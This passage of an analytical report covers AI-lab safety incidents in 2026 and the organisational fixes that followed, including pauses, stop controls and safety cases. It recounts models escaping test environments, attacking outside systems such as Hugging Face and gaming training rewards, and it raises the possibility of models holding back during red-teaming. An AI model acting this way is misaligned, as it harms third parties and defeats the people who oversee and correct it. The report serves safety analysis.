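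An Anthropic experiment also suggests that training contributed to the incidents. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments (sets of tasks with automatic scoring) in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models didn't behave as badly in the same simulations. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this behaviour, but not how much it contributed to the real incidents, and Anthropic says it was not the only cause.

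In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute gave a Claude model internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Nobody had misunderstood the model's access in that case. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Even excellent coordination within the company would not have provided that warning.

Hindsight also makes the organisational explanation look stronger than it is. On-call staff may see many odd alerts that lead to nothing, and neither company has published how many. Weak links between teams help explain why OpenAI was slow to stop its tests and why Anthropic was slow to notice its incidents, but they explain much less about why the models attacked anyone.

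### What the companies changed

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. It also paused some training in August and gave on-call staff a new rule for serious alerts, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also said it would specify which teams must help respond to misalignment, and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

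Even with these measures, another model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, so staff no longer have to rely on each project having its own way to shut down.

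Anthropic paused cyber tests of its unreleased models by outside organisations, and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It restarted the tests with a monitor that can block an attempted escape, end the task and alert a person. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand.

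Anthropic had imposed a broader freeze in April, before any of the incidents came to light. Teams were producing training environments faster than the company could vet them, so it stopped all changes to the ones in use for about a month. The monitoring staff rebuilt the system while the owners of the environments tested and fixed their own. They flagged over 10% of the environments for problems, and each had to pass a new review before returning. The freeze was a short period of close coordination in work that teams otherwise did more separately, the reverse of the temporary separation that Siggelkow and Levinthal simulated.

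### A safety case for a training run

On 28 September OpenAI proposed a more lasting way to connect the work. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have traditionally written safety cases before deploying a system (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). OpenAI would apply them earlier because a model can do harm during training or testing.

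The proposed guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. They include reviewing training data for tasks that reward cheating, attacking the company's own test environments to find gaps, and pausing a run automatically after a serious alert. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover how a model is later used inside or outside the company.

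A safety case can join teams' work because it makes each team state what it takes for granted. The table gives a much simplified example for a training run:

| Claim | Who supplies the evidence | What the claim takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to attack its surroundings | Alignment researchers | Training doesn't reward forbidden workarounds |
| If it tries, it can't get out | Security team | Shared services are as secure as the environment itself |
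| If it starts to get out, staff will stop it in time | Monitoring and incident response | Alerts reach someone who recognises the danger and can stop the run |

All three assumptions failed at OpenAI before or during July. Staff writing such a case in the spring might well have made the same mistakes. But by 27 June the responders had evidence against the assumption about shared services. If the company had suspended the case until someone addressed that evidence, the tests would have stopped two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

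OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It relies most on containment and monitoring during research, and more on alignment as a model gets wider access. It acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

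The wider discussion has moved in the same direction. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as risks now emerge during development. The institute wants to help the industry agree on good practice, not impose requirements. OpenAI's leaders later proposed that companies be required to show adequate safeguards before their models pass an agreed capability limit. InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open who would enforce the limits.

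### Four tests for a decision

A developer makes far too many decisions to write a safety case for each. The research on organisations and the incidents of 2026 suggest four questions that could help it choose which ones to plan jointly:

1. Can the company undo the error?
2. How soon does feedback arrive?
3. How many other teams does the decision affect?
4. How long does the safeguard take to build?

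Whether a joint plan is useful depends on how many other teams the decision affects. If a decision affects only one team but could lead to a permanent or hidden error, that team has reason to analyse the decision more carefully and perhaps ask an outsider to check it, but meetings with unaffected colleagues would add little.

If a decision affects several teams but they would soon notice a mistake and could easily reverse it, they can warn one another and adjust as they go. A joint plan is worth the effort when a decision affects several teams and a mistake would be permanent, slow to appear, or preventable only by a safeguard that takes a long time to build. It is also worth the effort when each team's change is worth making only if the other acts too, as in the two-team example of the test network.

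This scheme is an inference from the evidence, and nobody has tested whether developers that follow it have fewer serious incidents. Much of the research behind it comes from simulations or from firms that could survive their mistakes. The incident reports come from the companies involved.

### Six decisions

The table applies the four questions to six decisions. The times are rough judgements, and a company should replace them with its own.

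| Decision | Can the company undo an error? | How soon would it know? | Other teams affected | Time to build the safeguard | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | No, once someone has copied them | Perhaps never | Nearly all | Months to years | Joint plan |
| Starting a large training run | Partly | Days for some faults, perhaps never for hidden aims | Alignment, security, monitoring, policy | Months | Joint plan |
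| Designing a test environment | Usually, if the model stays inside | Hours to months | Security, monitoring, outside testers | Weeks to months | Joint plan for the boundary, evaluators for the tests |
| Choosing interpretability projects | Mostly, apart from lost time | Months to years | Few, until others rely on the results | Often years | One team |
| Adjusting a misuse filter | Usually | Days for common misuse, longer for rare cases | Few, if the filter still covers the same uses | Hours to days | One team, within agreed limits |
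| Making a public commitment | On paper, but trust returns slowly | Often years | Every team that has to keep it | As long as the slowest safeguard promised | Joint plan |

Securing model weights is the clearest case for a joint plan. As part of its April effort, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. The security team can design such a change, but the change affects how researchers, evaluators and engineers work each day. If they aren't ready for it, they may ask for exceptions that bring back the risk.

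A company can reverse some of the effects of a training run. In February, Anthropic noticed that one of its models was learning to game its rewards, restored a version from three days earlier and changed the training. Restoring an earlier version could not have undone the July break-in, because the agents had already acted on another company's systems. A joint plan should therefore focus on what a model could do outside the company during the run, and researchers should be free to correct ordinary faults as they find them.

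Evaluators can usually replace a bad test question without asking anyone. Changes to the test environment's boundary need a joint plan, because connecting the environment to a new service, switching off a filter or handing the test to an outside organisation changes what the security and monitoring teams have to do. The choice of tasks can also affect those teams, since impossible tasks made OpenAI's agents much more likely to probe the boundary. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that each task is solvable.

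Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is closer to ordinary research. A failed project wastes time but doesn't stop other teams, and nobody knows which method will work. The team should choose its own projects and pursue several ideas. It can no longer work entirely on its own once another team depends on a result. OpenAI's new monitors partly read a model's internal activity, so a researcher who found those readings unreliable would have to tell the monitoring team at once.

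A filter team should be able to block a new kind of fraud on the day it appears, but it should need wider agreement to loosen a filter against biological weapons, because a single failure there could do permanent harm. Which chats the filter covers also concerns other teams. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Adjusting the filter's sensitivity would not have closed the gap, because the filter wasn't running on those chats.

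Fulfilling a public commitment may take several departments years, so the policy team should check with each of them before announcing one. If only the policy team believes the commitment can be kept, the company will probably have to revise it. Anthropic already uses its public roadmap to push departments to work together, which is sensible if those departments agree that they can do what it promises.

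### What to fix and what to leave open

A joint plan can be short, like the three pages in which one of Eisenhardt's fast firms set out its strategy. It should settle four things:

- Interfaces, meaning what each team may assume about the others' work and what it must tell them. For example, evaluators may assume that a test environment has no route to the internet, and nobody may add a shared service to it without telling the security team.
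- Owners, meaning one named person for each safeguard and each gap between safeguards. The plan should also name who can stop work and who can allow it to restart. On 7 July OpenAI restarted its tests after repairing a server, when the larger problem was still in the model.
- Triggers, meaning the evidence that makes someone act without calling a meeting. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a good example because uncertainty leads to a pause.
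- Reserves of staff, computing power and time. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. A company with no spare capacity would have to give up about a sixth of that work to run the monitor.

Reserves are easy to neglect because they seem wasteful until something goes wrong. Anthropic moved 150 engineers from product work to security. A company can do this occasionally if its leaders are willing, but it would probably get help faster if it had decided beforehand who would move and which work would stop.

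The joint plan should let each team decide how to do its work. The security team shouldn't tell evaluators which abilities to test, and evaluators shouldn't tell alignment researchers which theory of misalignment to believe. Teams also need freedom to change their methods as models improve. If the plan specifies the result, such as "no tested model can reach the internet", the security team can replace an outdated barrier without rewriting the plan.

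Anthropic's instructions to outside testers are partly an interface of this kind. They require a sealed environment, a stated scope and monitoring during the test, but testers can use their own software and write their own tests. The rules for stating the scope cover even the wording. Testers should tell a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the first is still a clear instruction if someone has got the settings wrong.

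Plans also need a way to take in lessons from other companies. Anthropic found an incident from April only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar one. OpenAI has since published a framework for investigating and disclosing misalignment, along with six initial reports, which are listed on its *Safety Systems* page. Each developer should assign someone to read such reports and check which of the company's own assumptions they contradict.

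### What joint planning costs

Delay is the most obvious drawback of a joint plan. OpenAI says that meeting its higher security standards took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. A joint process also gets slower as more people have to approve each step. If five teams each have an independent 80% chance of answering a request within a day, the chance that all five do is about 33% (0.8⁵).

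Some of this delay falls on safety research. OpenAI's August restrictions also affected alignment work, though the company gave it priority in the move to secure environments. A developer could reduce the problem by setting a default for each kind of decision. For example, a team could change its research plan if nobody answered its request within two days, but could not connect a model to the internet without approval.

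A delay also matters more when rivals don't delay too. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. According to InfoCom's summary of a TechCrunch report, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to security incidents.

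Companies sometimes learn things from small steps that they couldn't have learned by planning. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks, which the company first gave to a limited number of its own staff. The model failed in ways that the existing tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on these failures, and then restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it found evidence that its agents had been involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The two cases fit the four tests fairly well. OpenAI could see the failures and withdraw the model in the first case, but in the second, the harm had reached another company before OpenAI understood what was happening.

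A joint plan can also spread one team's mistake to everyone. Suppose a training run has three safeguards, each of which would fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that an assumption behind all three is wrong, and that none of them works if it is. The chance that all three fail rises to about 2.1%. Cutting one safeguard's failure rate from 10% to 1% would barely change that figure, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared assumption. (These numbers are invented.)

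Teams that write a safety case together tend to adopt one another's view of the danger, which may make this problem worse. The company can ask people who had no part in the plan to look for flaws in it, as assumption-based planners recommend. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its test environments. This should expose many ordinary faults, though a model with hidden aims might hold back.

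The most serious drawback may be pressure on the people who judge the safety case. By the time it is ready, a company may have reserved the computers, announced a release date and told hundreds of staff to prepare. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use longer than they should have been. Anthropic doesn't say why, and honest error may be enough to explain it. But a reviewer who knows that a warning will delay a colleague's work has another reason to dismiss it.

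To illustrate how much this pressure can matter with invented numbers, suppose 10% of proposed training runs are unsafe. If careful reviewers approve 95% of the safe runs and 20% of the unsafe ones, about 2.3% of the runs they approve are unsafe. If reviewers under pressure approve 99% of the safe runs and 60% of the unsafe ones, that share rises to about 6.3%. Their approval is still evidence that a run is safe, but much weaker evidence than the company's leaders may think.

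OpenAI's proposal contains two partial remedies. The company would set limits in advance that block a run, for example if a model too often recognises that it is being tested, and it would keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. Both make it harder to reinterpret bad evidence, but managers could still change the limits. An outside reviewer who could see the failed tests as well as the finished case would be a stronger check, provided the company can't choose which weeks the reviewer looks at.
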